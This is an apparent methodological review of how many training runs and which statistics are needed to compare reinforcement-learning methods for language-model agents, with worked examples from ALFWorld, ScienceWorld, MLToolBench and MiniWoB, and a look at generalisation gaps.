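An average near 100 per cent limits how low any single run can be, because no run can score above 100. On ScienceWorld's seen tasks, PPO+EPO has a converged score of 96.8 per cent over three runs, so each run must have averaged at least 90 per cent. Plain PPO's score is 38.4 per cent, so at most one of its three runs can have averaged above 60. All three EPO runs therefore did much better than at least two of the PPO runs.

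An average in the middle of the scale gives much less information about individual runs than one near either end. PPO's 72.3 per cent on ALFWorld could come from three runs near 72, or from two at 95 and one at 27. Readers can't tell from the averaged curve whether a method usually works but sometimes fails, or is always mediocre.

If the unsmoothed average drops by 20 points between two checkpoints, at least one run dropped by 20 points or more, though some of that may be test noise. But a flat average can hide a fall in one run that is offset by a rise in another.

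Small differences in learning speed need more caution. Xu and colleagues report that the full version of EPO converged about 20 training steps sooner on ALFWorld than the version without its entropy penalty (they write "episodes", apparently meaning steps). If convergence times varied as much as in the three GRPO+EPO runs on ScienceWorld, where the standard deviation was 28 steps, the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages would be 28 × √(2/3), or about 23 steps. The ALFWorld runs levelled off at more similar times, so the true error may be smaller, but three runs of each version aren't enough to establish a 20-step lead.

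### Three runs or twenty

Averaged training curves can look very different even when the method is the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so one split shows that such a difference is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs.

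In *CRAX*, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which agents must earn rewards while limiting unsafe behaviour, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding runs more systematically. They trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, and calculated the 95 per cent confidence interval of the final scores for different numbers of seeds.

| Seeds | Typical half-width, as a share of the average score |
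|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | About 40% |
| 5 | About 22% |

With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, and their ranking remained unclear. The intervals narrowed much more slowly after five seeds, though this depended on the task. With ten seeds, their width was about 5 per cent of the average on the two easiest tasks and still about 30 per cent on the three hardest.

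These agents learned physical control from scratch and were not language models. Language-model agents start with useful knowledge, and their scores often vary by only a few percentage points between seeds. The percentages from CRAX are therefore a poor guide to the error in an ALFWorld score. The way the interval shrinks as runs are added applies more generally. For a given standard deviation s, the half-width of a t-interval is 2.48s with three runs, 1.24s with five, 0.72s with ten and 0.47s with twenty.

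On two of the tasks, pushing a block and reaching a target with a robot arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, and later runs scored differently. If scores were normally distributed, a three-run t-interval would be narrower than a typical 20-run one less than 4 per cent of the time. Occasional failures are a more likely explanation, since Tomilin and colleagues note that agents sometimes failed to learn a useful policy. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

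*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same risk for DQN, which had a long tail of poor runs in a simulated moon-landing task. An average over three seeds would most likely reflect only the good runs and hide the instability. A narrow band from three runs may therefore mean that a method is reliable, or that its failures are too rare to have appeared. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* says five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed.

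### Showing the runs themselves

The simplest remedy is to plot every run as a thin line. This needs no extra training and would reveal the three jumps or the single failure in the examples. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest also highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. Each highlighted line shows what one agent actually did, unlike an average taken separately at each step. They acknowledge that the outer percentiles are imprecise when there are few runs, but argue that the plot is still useful with about five. With three runs, the highlighted runs are the worst, middle and best.

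When there isn't room for a plot, researchers can report numbers for stability. Chan and colleagues propose measuring variation within each run and between runs separately. Their measures use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the average of the worst share α of the results:

| What varies | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in one run | Spread | Interquartile range of the changes from one test to the next, within a sliding window |
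| Checkpoints in one run | Short-term risk | Average of the worst share α of those changes |
| Checkpoints in one run | Long-term risk | Average of the worst share α of drawdowns, each the current score minus the highest so far |
| Training runs | Spread | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each one |
| Training runs | Risk | Average final score of the worst share α of runs |

For example, a run with success rates of 0.60, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.80 has a largest short-term drop of 0.45. Its drawdown at the last test is 0.05, because it has nearly returned to its peak. For the runs ending at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the median is 0.95 and the worst third is 0.05. Together they describe the runs far better than the average of 0.65.

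Chan and colleagues applied the measures to simulated control tasks, with 30 runs of each algorithm. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Algorithms can therefore rank differently on typical performance and on reliability.

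The measures within a run need larger tests than those common on ALFWorld. With 16 episodes per test and a constant success rate of 72 per cent, the difference between two successive tests has a standard error of 16 points. Over 30 tests, even an agent with that constant rate would probably show a drop of about 30 points between some pair of successive tests. The worst run also tends to look worse as the number of runs grows, for the same reason that the best checkpoint tends to look better as more checkpoints are tested. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of runs for each method.

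### The last checkpoint or the last several

Researchers must choose how to turn the end of each training run into a score. Corazza and colleagues compared two ways. They tested each agent 501 times during training, on 50 episodes each time. Their main score is the last point of a smoothed curve, which mostly reflects the last ten or so tests. The other score uses only the final checkpoint.

The choice of scoring rule did not change their main conclusions. In both simulated worlds, TCIRL stayed within one point of an agent that knew the hidden rule from the start, and ahead of a DQN agent that could see its last four observations. On the smoothed scores, it led the DQN agent by 45.5 points in the treatment task and 18.1 in a second task about traffic lights. Leads this large, averaged over 50 seeds, are unlikely to depend much on the scoring rule.

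DQN's scores varied more widely across seeds when measured at the final checkpoint alone. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the score of a typical TCIRL run had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, compared with 5.1 to 21.0 points for the DQN agents, depending on the version and the task. During those 20 checkpoints in the treatment task, 39 of the 50 DQN runs with four observations dropped at least once from triggering recovery in at least 90 per cent of test episodes to 20 per cent or less.

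With three runs instead of 50, the choice could matter a great deal. A standard deviation of 21 points between checkpoints adds a standard error of about 3 points (21/√50) to an average of 50 final checkpoints, but about 12 points (21/√3) to an average of three. Averaging ten late checkpoints per run would reduce the 12 points to about 4 if the checkpoints were independent, giving a better estimate of the method's typical performance late in training. But a developer who keeps the last checkpoint of a single run still faces the full standard deviation of 21 points, so the variation between late checkpoints is worth reporting next to their average.

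## When a difference between two training methods is real

If one method averages 78 per cent over three runs and another averages 73, the gap may come from the methods or from their random seeds. More runs can show which, but detecting a small difference requires far more runs than most papers report.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each method has n runs, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5 per cent of the time when the methods are equally good. To pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true difference Δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

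n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

| True difference | Runs per method if σ is 5 points | Runs per method if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 |

Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, and concludes that most published gains of 2 points are based on too few runs to support them. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many runs.

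With three runs per method and a σ of 5 points, the smallest detectable difference is 11.4 points. This figure is optimistic because the formula treats σ as known. Researchers have to estimate σ from their six scores, which leaves four degrees of freedom and raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors. The smallest detectable difference is then about 15 points, and a true difference of 5 points would be significant only about 16 per cent of the time. The correction is minor with more runs, raising the number needed to detect a 5-point difference from 16 per method to 17.

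Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With three runs per method and a measured standard deviation of 5 points, a lead has to reach 11.3 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant lead with that standard deviation is more than twice the true one. Verma's reporting guide labels a 5-point gain over three runs "suggestive", although the caption calls it defensible. "Suggestive", the more cautious label, is right when the standard deviation is 5 points.

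Verma also warns that σ should be the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of one test. The measured spread between runs still includes some testing error. In the earlier example with 96 test episodes per run, a true seed spread of 5 points was measured as 6.8, which would raise the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point difference from 16 to 29. Testing each run on more episodes can remove most of that increase without more training.

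A steadier training method also reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the standard deviation to about a third, and the runs needed from 56 to 6 or 7. This doesn't show which version is better. Verma had also claimed, from a single seed, that the 4-bit version matched the 16-bit version's quality, but later retracted the claim.

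### Training both methods with the same seeds

If a seed that suits one method tends to suit the other, researchers can train both with the same seeds and compare them pair by pair, so that part of the luck cancels. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses this design. With n shared seeds, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation ρ between the two methods' scores, the average difference has the variance

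(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number, from 16 runs to 8. A correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative one makes the comparison less precise.

Sharma's evidence comes from a simulated economy of 100 households in which a government learns its tax policy. Sharma ran each of 22 seeds with and without a universal basic income, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between the paired results. When the government's goal combined output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95 per cent interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052 when Sharma paired the runs, and −0.018 to 0.097 when Sharma treated them as independent.

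Sharma suggests that the seed largely decided which of a few tax regimes the government settled on, whether or not basic income was available. With language-model agents, a shared seed can give both methods the same order of tasks, but after the first few updates the two models write different text and collect different episodes. The correlation between the two methods' results could therefore be much weaker than in the economic simulation.

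Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With three pairs, they fall from four to two, which raises the threshold from 2.78 to 4.30 standard errors. If the measured spreads are accurate, the paired interval is narrower than the independent one only when the correlation ρ is above about 0.58. With 16 seeds, pairing raises the threshold only slightly.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

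One failed run can greatly lower a method's average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 5, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 and 95 per cent, their ordinary mean is 68.8 and their interquartile mean is 75. In the paper's Atari experiments, detecting the same improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

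The interquartile mean hides rare failures. Replacing the 5 in this example with 69 would leave it at 75. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024), which argues that benchmarks alone can't establish which algorithm is better, uses the ordinary mean so that the worst runs count. For trained agents, it makes sense to report both means.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* uses a stratified bootstrap to put an interval around such a score. The procedure randomly draws N runs, with replacement, from each task's N runs, then recalculates the overall score from all the draws. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. On 26 Atari games, the intervals were reliable from about 10 runs per game but too narrow with three.

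A 95 per cent bootstrap interval from three runs of a single task can contain the true average only 75 per cent of the time. The bootstrap draws the lowest run all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. This is more than the 2.5 per cent that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval extends from the lowest score to the highest. It therefore misses the true average whenever all three runs land on the same side of it, which happens 25 per cent of the time if each run is equally likely to land above or below.

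A bootstrap for ALFWorld should resample whole runs, because a language-model agent usually learns all six task categories in one run. The same random variation then affects all six category scores, and stratifying by category doesn't make them independent. In Atari, each game has its own separately trained agents, so three runs on each of 26 games give 78 independent results.

Jordan and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals can fail even with many more runs. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic environments, about 334,000 times per combination, to get nearly exact averages. They simulated 1,000 experiments for each of several numbers of seeds and checked how often the intervals missed the true value. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals failed too often at 10 seeds, the smallest number tested. They give the number of seeds needed as about 100 in the text but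 50 in a figure caption.

This looks stricter than the Atari result because the two tests differ. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals of all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and corrected for the many comparisons by using much more extreme percentiles, which are hard to estimate from 10 runs. Ten runs may be enough for a single comparison, but neither study supports trusting a bootstrap with three.

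However the interval is calculated, it should be for the difference between the two training methods' averages. Readers often check instead whether the two separate intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. If both averages have the same standard error e, their 95 per cent intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92e apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77e.

### A clear lead over three seeds

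*MLToolBench* compares two reinforcement-learning methods for training a 35-billion-parameter agent that develops machine-learning models. Outcome-only training rewards the agent for success at the end. SPICE also rewards individual tool calls. A frozen copy of the model scores each call by how much a summary of a verified solution raises the probability the copy assigns to that call.

The in-distribution test has 25 tasks that combine training templates with new data, and the out-of-distribution test has 10 tasks with new data sources or prediction targets. Each agent attempts every task ten times. The success rates, in per cent, are:

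| Seed | Outcome-only, in-distribution | SPICE, in-distribution | Outcome-only, out-of-distribution | SPICE, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 48.0 | 69.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1337 | 46.8 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 47.0 |
| 2026 | 48.8 | 68.8 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Average | 47.9 | 68.7 | 43.0 | 48.0 |

On both tests, all three SPICE runs beat all three outcome-only runs. That alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because two equally good methods would separate this completely on a given test 10 per cent of the time. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every score in one group beats every score in the other. A significance test based only on ranks can't reach the 5 per cent level with fewer than four runs per method.

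The size of SPICE's leads adds much more evidence that the difference is real. SPICE is ahead by 20.8 points in-distribution (95 per cent t-interval 18.9 to 22.7) and by 5.0 points out-of-distribution (2.7 to 7.3).

These intervals depend on surprisingly small measured standard deviations, 0.6 to 1.0 points over 250 in-distribution attempts and 1.0 point over 100 out-of-distribution attempts. Suppose p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, and p(1 − p) averages 0.1 across tasks, which is modest for agents that succeed about half the time. Random word choice during testing would then give standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.2 points. Perhaps these agents nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on each task, or the runs happened to agree. If the standard deviations were really 2.0 and 3.2 points, the in-distribution interval would be about 18 to 24 points, but the out-of-distribution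 interval would be roughly 0 to 10.

The number of tasks also matters. The five-point out-of-distribution lead is five more successes in 100 attempts, and a single task could account for all of them. The in-distribution lead is 52 more successes in 250 attempts, which must come from at least six tasks. The in-distribution lead is therefore convincing, but only for this model and starting point, because all six runs begin from the same supervised model. Confirming the out-of-distribution lead would require more tasks.

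### Comparing generalisation gaps

To find out whether one method generalises better than another, researchers have to compare the gaps between each method's scores on familiar and unseen task variants. A run's two scores usually rise and fall together, since an agent that learned well tends to do well on both tests. Researchers should therefore calculate the gap within each run before averaging.

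Suppose three runs score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on seen tasks and 62, 71 and 83 per cent on unseen ones. The gaps are 8, 9 and 7 points, with a mean of 8 and a standard error of 0.6. Someone who had only the two averages and their standard deviations, and treated the seen and unseen scores as independent, would calculate the same mean gap but a standard error of 8.4. They would conclude that the runs provide almost no information about the gap, even though it is similar in all three.

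The MLToolBench scores allow the same calculation. Neither test repeats training tasks, so the difference between their scores reflects only the shift, not memory. This difference is 4.0, 4.8 and 5.8 points for outcome-only training, and 21.2, 21.0 and 19.8 for SPICE. The averages differ by 15.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 13.9 to 17.7 if the runs are independent.

SPICE has by far the larger gap, but it also scores higher on both tests. Its in-distribution gains partly carried over. A method that learned nothing could have a gap of zero, so a gap means little without the two scores.

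The two methods used the same three seeds, so their results can also be compared seed by seed. This paired comparison gives a wider interval, 11.7 to 19.9 points, partly because the two methods' gaps happen to move in opposite directions across the seeds. Researchers should decide whether to pair before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose whichever interval suits them.

### Eighteen runs without a credible gain

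Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, tested whether GRPO improves an agent that has already had supervised training. The agent, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters, does tasks from MiniWoB, a collection of small web pages where it has to click, type or select something. They trained it 18 times, varying the learning rate (the size of each update), the seed, the starting model, the clipping, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

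Every agent attempted the same 55 episodes, five test seeds for each of 11 tasks, and always chose its most probable words. The supervised agent completed 27 episodes (49.1 per cent), and the best GRPO agents each completed 29 (52.7 per cent).

Because the episodes match, Gan and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which uses only the episodes where two agents get different results. If training made no difference, each such episode would be equally likely to favour either agent. For one of the two best settings, the p-value is 0.50, which is the result when the trained agent gains two episodes and loses none, since 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Even with no losses, the trained agent would need six gains, or 11 percentage points, for a p-value below 0.05. The 55 episodes could therefore rule out a large gain but not a moderate one.

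In a larger test with 25 seeds per task, one run beat the supervised agent by 5.1 points over 275 episodes. McNemar's test gave p = 0.001, but it treats the episodes as independent, and 25 episodes of one task mostly measure the same skill. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of episodes, the 95 per cent interval for the gain reached zero.

Gan and colleagues then trained that setting with six seeds. The agents scored 49.1, 52.7, 45.5, 49.1, 50.9 and 50.9 per cent, an average of 49.7. The researchers conclude that the 5.1 points came from a lucky training seed. All six scores are multiples of 1/55, so they apparently come from the smaller test, which has 55 episodes. Running all six agents on the 275 episodes would have been a stronger check, but a t-interval over the six runs still puts the average gain on the smaller test between −2.0 and 3.2 points.

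Failing to find a gain doesn't show that there is none, so Gan and colleagues used an equivalence test. A setting passes if the 90 per cent interval of the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Four of the five strongest settings passed on the larger evaluation. Each result comes from one trained agent, so it reflects variation between tasks but not between seeds.

Some settings clearly reduced success. At a learning rate of 0.00001, success fell to 33.3 per cent, and at 0.00002 it fell to zero. The lowest rate, 0.000003, left the agent's behaviour almost unchanged.

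A flat result could also mean that the training code was broken. To check, Gan and colleagues ran the same code on ten other tasks, chosen because the supervised agent succeeded more often when it sampled its words at random than when it picked the most probable ones. The supervised agent completed 20 per cent of episodes on these tasks. Five of six GRPO runs improved on that, the best by 22 points (interval 8 to 40). The average gain over all six runs, which avoids the bias of picking the best, was 13 points.

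Gan and colleagues explain the contrast by the fact that GRPO trains on sampled attempts, so in their view it can help only where sampling already beats the most probable choice. On the original 11 tasks, sampling succeeded in 32 to 38 per cent of attempts, well below the 49.1 per cent for the most probable choice. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in their starting success rate. And if the test repeated the episodes used to choose the ten tasks, some improvement would be likely by chance, because any change to the agent could help on episodes it had happened to fail.

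The paper describes the original tasks as "largely mastered", although the agent failed half the episodes. The average combines tasks the agent almost always completed with much harder ones. On the tasks of intermediate difficulty, the supervised agent completed 13 of 35 episodes and the best GRPO agent completed 15, so training left room for improvement.

### When more runs cost too much

Repeating runs takes a lot of server time. Each ALFWorld run took Xu and colleagues 18 to 31 hours, so three runs for each of two methods would occupy one server for about 5 to 8 days. If σ is 5, detecting a 5-point difference would take 16 runs per method, or 24 to 41 days in total, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 99 runs per method, or 149 to 256 days.

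Smaller models take less compute to train, but they may not learn the task, as Xu and colleagues found. Findings can also change with model size. In Gan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, a harmful learning rate made the late layers use far fewer independent directions, and the agent's choices got worse too. The 8-billion-parameter model lost as many directions, but its most probable next word stayed the same in 95 per cent of the situations they checked.

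Making fewer claims is a better way to save runs. Xu and colleagues used 24 runs to compare four methods in two environments, with three seeds each. Using 24 runs to compare two methods in one environment would give 12 per method and lower the smallest detectable difference from 11.4 to 5.7 points, assuming σ is 5. Fewer comparisons also produce fewer false positives. Eighteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one, and correcting for this would raise the requirement from 16 runs per method to about 30.

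*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) spreads its budget across 240 training configurations for a model with 8 billion parameters, and uses bootstrapping to study how best to divide computation between imitation and GRPO. This design is useful for finding which settings tend to work, because every run adds information about several settings at once. It is less suited to measuring how reliable any one configuration is.

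Jordan and colleagues recommend more cautious claims about rankings and more experiments on how a method works. In their survey of 144 reinforcement-learning papers from a 2022 conference, 91 per cent contained benchmarks but only 35 per cent contained such experiments. Some of these experiments need no further training. For example, MLToolBench hid the results of diagnostic tools from agents that were already trained, and success fell by 14.8 points for the SPICE agent but only 1.6 for the outcome-only agent. Each agent was compared with itself, with and without the results, so luck in training can't explain either drop, though luck could still affect how much a newly trained agent relies on the tools.

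A single run can support a limited claim. Verma's example is a system that speeds up text generation by guessing several words ahead. One run gave a result for each of many prompts, the results varied little, and changing the temperature moved them by only 1.6 points. Verma could therefore bound the error at about 2 points. One ALFWorld run can likewise show that a particular checkpoint completes 85 per cent of 134 tasks, with a standard error of 3 points, or that a method can produce such an agent. It can't show that the method is stable or that it scores 2 points higher than another.

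Researchers can publish the result of every run, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends. This takes almost no extra work and lets others combine experiments. If two groups each train both methods three times, pooling their results gives six runs per method and lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11.4 to 8.1 points. Because the groups' software and settings will differ, researchers should compare the methods within each group first and then average the differences.

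### What a paper should report

- The score of every run on every test, with its seed, and the gap for each run
- The difference between the methods with an interval, and how the researchers calculated it
- The number of distinct test tasks and of attempts at each
- The rule for choosing checkpoints, fixed before the final test
- Every setting tried, and which comparison the researchers planned in advance
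- The starting model, the test settings and the software versions

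## How trained agents do on new variants of familiar tasks

On ALFWorld, agents trained with reinforcement learning complete new variants of the training categories almost as often as familiar ones. On ScienceWorld, the published gaps between familiar and new variants range from about zero to 24 points, and both extremes appear in the same table.

### Gaps close to zero

The converged scores of Xu and colleagues on seen and unseen variants give eight generalisation gaps:

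| Environment | Method | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | PPO | 72.3% | 70.9% | 1.4 points |
| ALFWorld | PPO+EPO | 73.4% | 74.3% | −0.9 |
| ALFWorld | GRPO | 63.3% | 63.5% | −0.2 |
| ALFWorld | GRPO+EPO | 75.8% | 75.4% | 0.4 |
| ScienceWorld | PPO | 38.4% | 39.1% | −0.7 |
| ScienceWorld | PPO+EPO | 96.8% | 96.2% | 0.6 |
| ScienceWorld | GRPO | 81.6% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| ScienceWorld | GRPO+EPO | 83.8% | 81.3% | 2.5 |

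Sampling error alone could produce gaps of this size. If each test had 16 episodes, the standard error of a gap is about 4 points on ALFWorld and 1 to 5 points on ScienceWorld, depending on the method. The 2.5-point gap slightly exceeds its standard error, and the other gaps do not exceed theirs.

The gaps are smaller than chance would usually produce. Even if the true gaps were all zero, with standard errors this large, eight results would fall this close to zero only about 1 per cent of the time. Perhaps the tests were larger than they appear from the scores, or the seen and unseen tests shared some tasks. Readers could check both explanations with a list of the test tasks.

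Xu and colleagues write that the baseline methods degrade substantially on unseen variants, but the converged scores don't show this. Without EPO, the four gaps between seen and unseen scores range from −0.7 to 1.4 points. The baselines are unstable on unseen tasks, but their average score there is no lower than on seen tasks.

Gaps between best scores are much noisier than gaps between converged scores. In the same experiments, they range from −6.3 points for PPO+EPO to 8.3 points for plain PPO, both on ALFWorld. The converged gaps of these two methods differ by only 2.3 points, so a reader who looked only at best scores could overestimate how much EPO improves generalisation.

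Gaps between seen and unseen tasks are also small in tests on all of ALFWorld's validation tasks. Zhen and colleagues' agents, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, score 96.4 to 97.9 per cent on seen tasks and 97.0 to 97.8 per cent on unseen ones. These agents learn from demonstrations and then from stored episodes rather than fresh attempts. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a released 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GiGPO, which completed 97.1 per cent of seen tasks and 91.8 per cent of unseen ones. The 5.3-point gap is nearly twice its standard error, so it may be real, but it comes from one checkpoint of one run.

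### Two answers for ScienceWorld

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RLVMR*, argue that agents rewarded only for success learn to find solutions without learning to reason coherently, and therefore generalise badly. Their agent labels its steps as planning, exploration or reflection. They reward it both for completing the task and, using simple rules, for steps that help solve the problem.

Xu and colleagues copied the following success rates from the RLVMR paper. All four agents use Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

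| Agent | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.1% | 28.5% | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| Supervised training only | 63.3% | 57.0% | 36.7% | 32.0% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 90.2% | 53.4% | 35.2% |
| RLVMR | 91.4% | 91.8% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

On ALFWorld, the two reinforcement-trained agents show no gap between familiar tasks and new variants of them. On ScienceWorld, the gap is 18.2 points for GiGPO and 24.2 for RLVMR. Zhang and colleagues also report 83.6 per cent on their most difficult unseen split. That figure almost certainly comes from ALFWorld, because their agent completed only 43.0 per cent of the new variants in ScienceWorld. If so, the agent's success rate is 8 points lower on the hardest split than on new variants of familiar tasks.

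The scores on new variants give little support to the claim that rewarding reasoning steps improves generalisation. On ScienceWorld, RLVMR's score drops more between seen and unseen tasks than that of GiGPO, which has no such rewards. Relative to the untrained model, RLVMR gained 59.4 points on seen tasks and 31.7 on unseen ones, so 53 per cent of its gain carried over, compared with 52 per cent for GiGPO. RLVMR does better than GiGPO on seen tasks and keeps some of that lead on unseen ones, but both lose about the same share of what they learned.

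Xu and colleagues found almost no gap on ScienceWorld with the same base model, which is hard to reconcile with these gaps. The difference could have several causes.

Chance does not explain these differences. Most of the copied scores are multiples of 1/128 or 1/256, which suggests tests of at least 128 episodes. With 128 episodes on each side, the standard error of a ScienceWorld gap is about 6 points, so RLVMR's gap is four standard errors from zero and GiGPO's is three. The PPO+EPO agent of Xu and colleagues completed 96.2 per cent of unseen tasks, and sampling error is too small to have hidden an 18-point gap there.

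The choice of checkpoint could explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues list the copied results in their column of best scores. If Zhang and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its seen score and then ran it on the unseen test, this would inflate only the seen score. With 128 episodes per test, the excess would be about 5 points for the best of 6 checkpoints and 8 for the best of 30. Most of RLVMR's gap would remain unexplained.

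Supervised training before reinforcement learning could also help explain RLVMR's gap on ScienceWorld. Xu and colleagues didn't use it, whereas they say RLVMR relies on expert episodes annotated by a stronger model. Imitating experts could teach routines that suit only the substances in the demonstrations. But the agent with supervised training alone has a ScienceWorld gap of just 4.7 points. RLVMR also has no gap on ALFWorld, so starting from demonstrations doesn't always produce one. Training the same agent with and without demonstrations would show how much they contribute.

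The most likely cause is that the two groups tested on different tasks. Plain GRPO completes 81.6 per cent of seen ScienceWorld tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiments, whereas the copied GiGPO agent completes 53.4 per cent. GiGPO extends GRPO and usually does better, so its 28-point deficit on familiar tasks suggests a harder test, or at least very different training.

Untrained models' scores also suggest that the unseen ScienceWorld tasks are harder, relative to the seen ones, in the results that Zhen and colleagues list than in the copied results. In the copied results, all three untrained models score higher on the unseen tasks than on the seen ones, by 3.5 to 9.2 points. In Zhen and colleagues' list, GPT-4 scores 6.2 points lower on the unseen tasks. The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable, because Zhen and colleagues give partial credit.

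Researchers choose their ScienceWorld tasks in different ways. *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to write plans for agents, uses the benchmark's validation set as the seen test and the original test set as the unseen one. An agent might boil water in training and have to boil lead in the unseen test. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) trains and tests on 15 selected task types. Xu and colleagues don't list their test tasks.

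Zhen and colleagues' agents fall between the two extremes, with ScienceWorld gaps of 3.8 to 5.1 points for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 had a 6.2-point gap on the same tests, which suggests that their unseen tasks are simply a little harder. That can't explain the copied results, because the untrained models scored higher on the unseen tasks. In that experiment, training helped much more on familiar variants than on new ones.

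So neither zero nor 24 points is a safe estimate of how much a trained agent's performance drops on a new ScienceWorld variant. To resolve the conflict, someone would have to run both groups' agents and the untrained model on the same published list of variations.

### The unseen ALFWorld tasks by category

Agents score so high on ALFWorld overall that they fail only a handful of tasks. Zhen and colleagues break down their 8-billion-parameter agent's results on the 134 unseen tasks. *PGPO* (2026) does the same for two reinforcement-learning methods, HGPO and PGPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

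| Category | Tasks | Zhen and colleagues | HGPO | PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 24 | 100% | 79.6% | 79.7% |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 100% | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| Clean and place | 31 | 100% | 90.9% | 83.7% |
| Heat and place | 23 | 100% | 91.8% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place | 21 | 100% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Place two objects | 17 | 82.4% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| All | 134 | 97.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% |

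Zhen and colleagues' agent failed three tasks, all of which involved placing two objects. It succeeded on 14 of the 17 two-object tasks, or 82.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 59 to 94. Each task in this category changes the success rate by 5.9 percentage points. If the three failures had fallen on tasks at random, they would have landed in the same category only about 3 per cent of the time, so two-object tasks are probably harder for this agent. They also take longer, at 26.6 steps on average compared with 10.6 to 17.1 for the other categories.

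Other agents are weak on different tasks. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) also finds GiGPO weakest on two-object tasks in unseen rooms, while GRPO does poorly there on both two-object and lamp tasks. PGPO does well on two-object tasks but worst on placing a single object, the simplest category. Agents with similar totals can have quite different abilities. PGPO's total is within a point of HGPO's, but the two methods differ by 10.8 points on two-object tasks and 7.2 on cleaning.

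Researchers can give the small categories more weight by averaging the six categories' success rates, as *ECOS* (2026) does. This lowers Zhen and colleagues' score from 97.8 to 97.1 per cent. It also makes each two-object task count for about 1 point of the total instead of 0.75, so luck in this smallest category affects the average more.

None of these breakdowns shows that newness causes the failures. An agent that fails to place two objects in a new kitchen may also fail in familiar ones. Checking this would require the same breakdown for the seen tasks, where two-object tasks are also few (24 of 140).

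Scores on ScienceWorld vary far more by task type. The same 8-billion-parameter agent scores 100 on eight of the 24 types in the unseen test, including finding an animal and using a thermometer. It scores 68.9 on boiling, 55.0 on freezing and 39.1 on measuring a melting point. It averages 43.4 on growing fruit without completing any attempt, because intermediate steps earn partial credit. The overall score of 77.8 is therefore a poor predictor of the agent's score on any particular experiment.

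### Why a new room costs so little

A new ALFWorld room changes little except where the agent has to search. The plan for each task category stays the same, and training repeats it hundreds of times with different objects and rooms, so the agent earns more reward by learning the plan than by memorising a single route.

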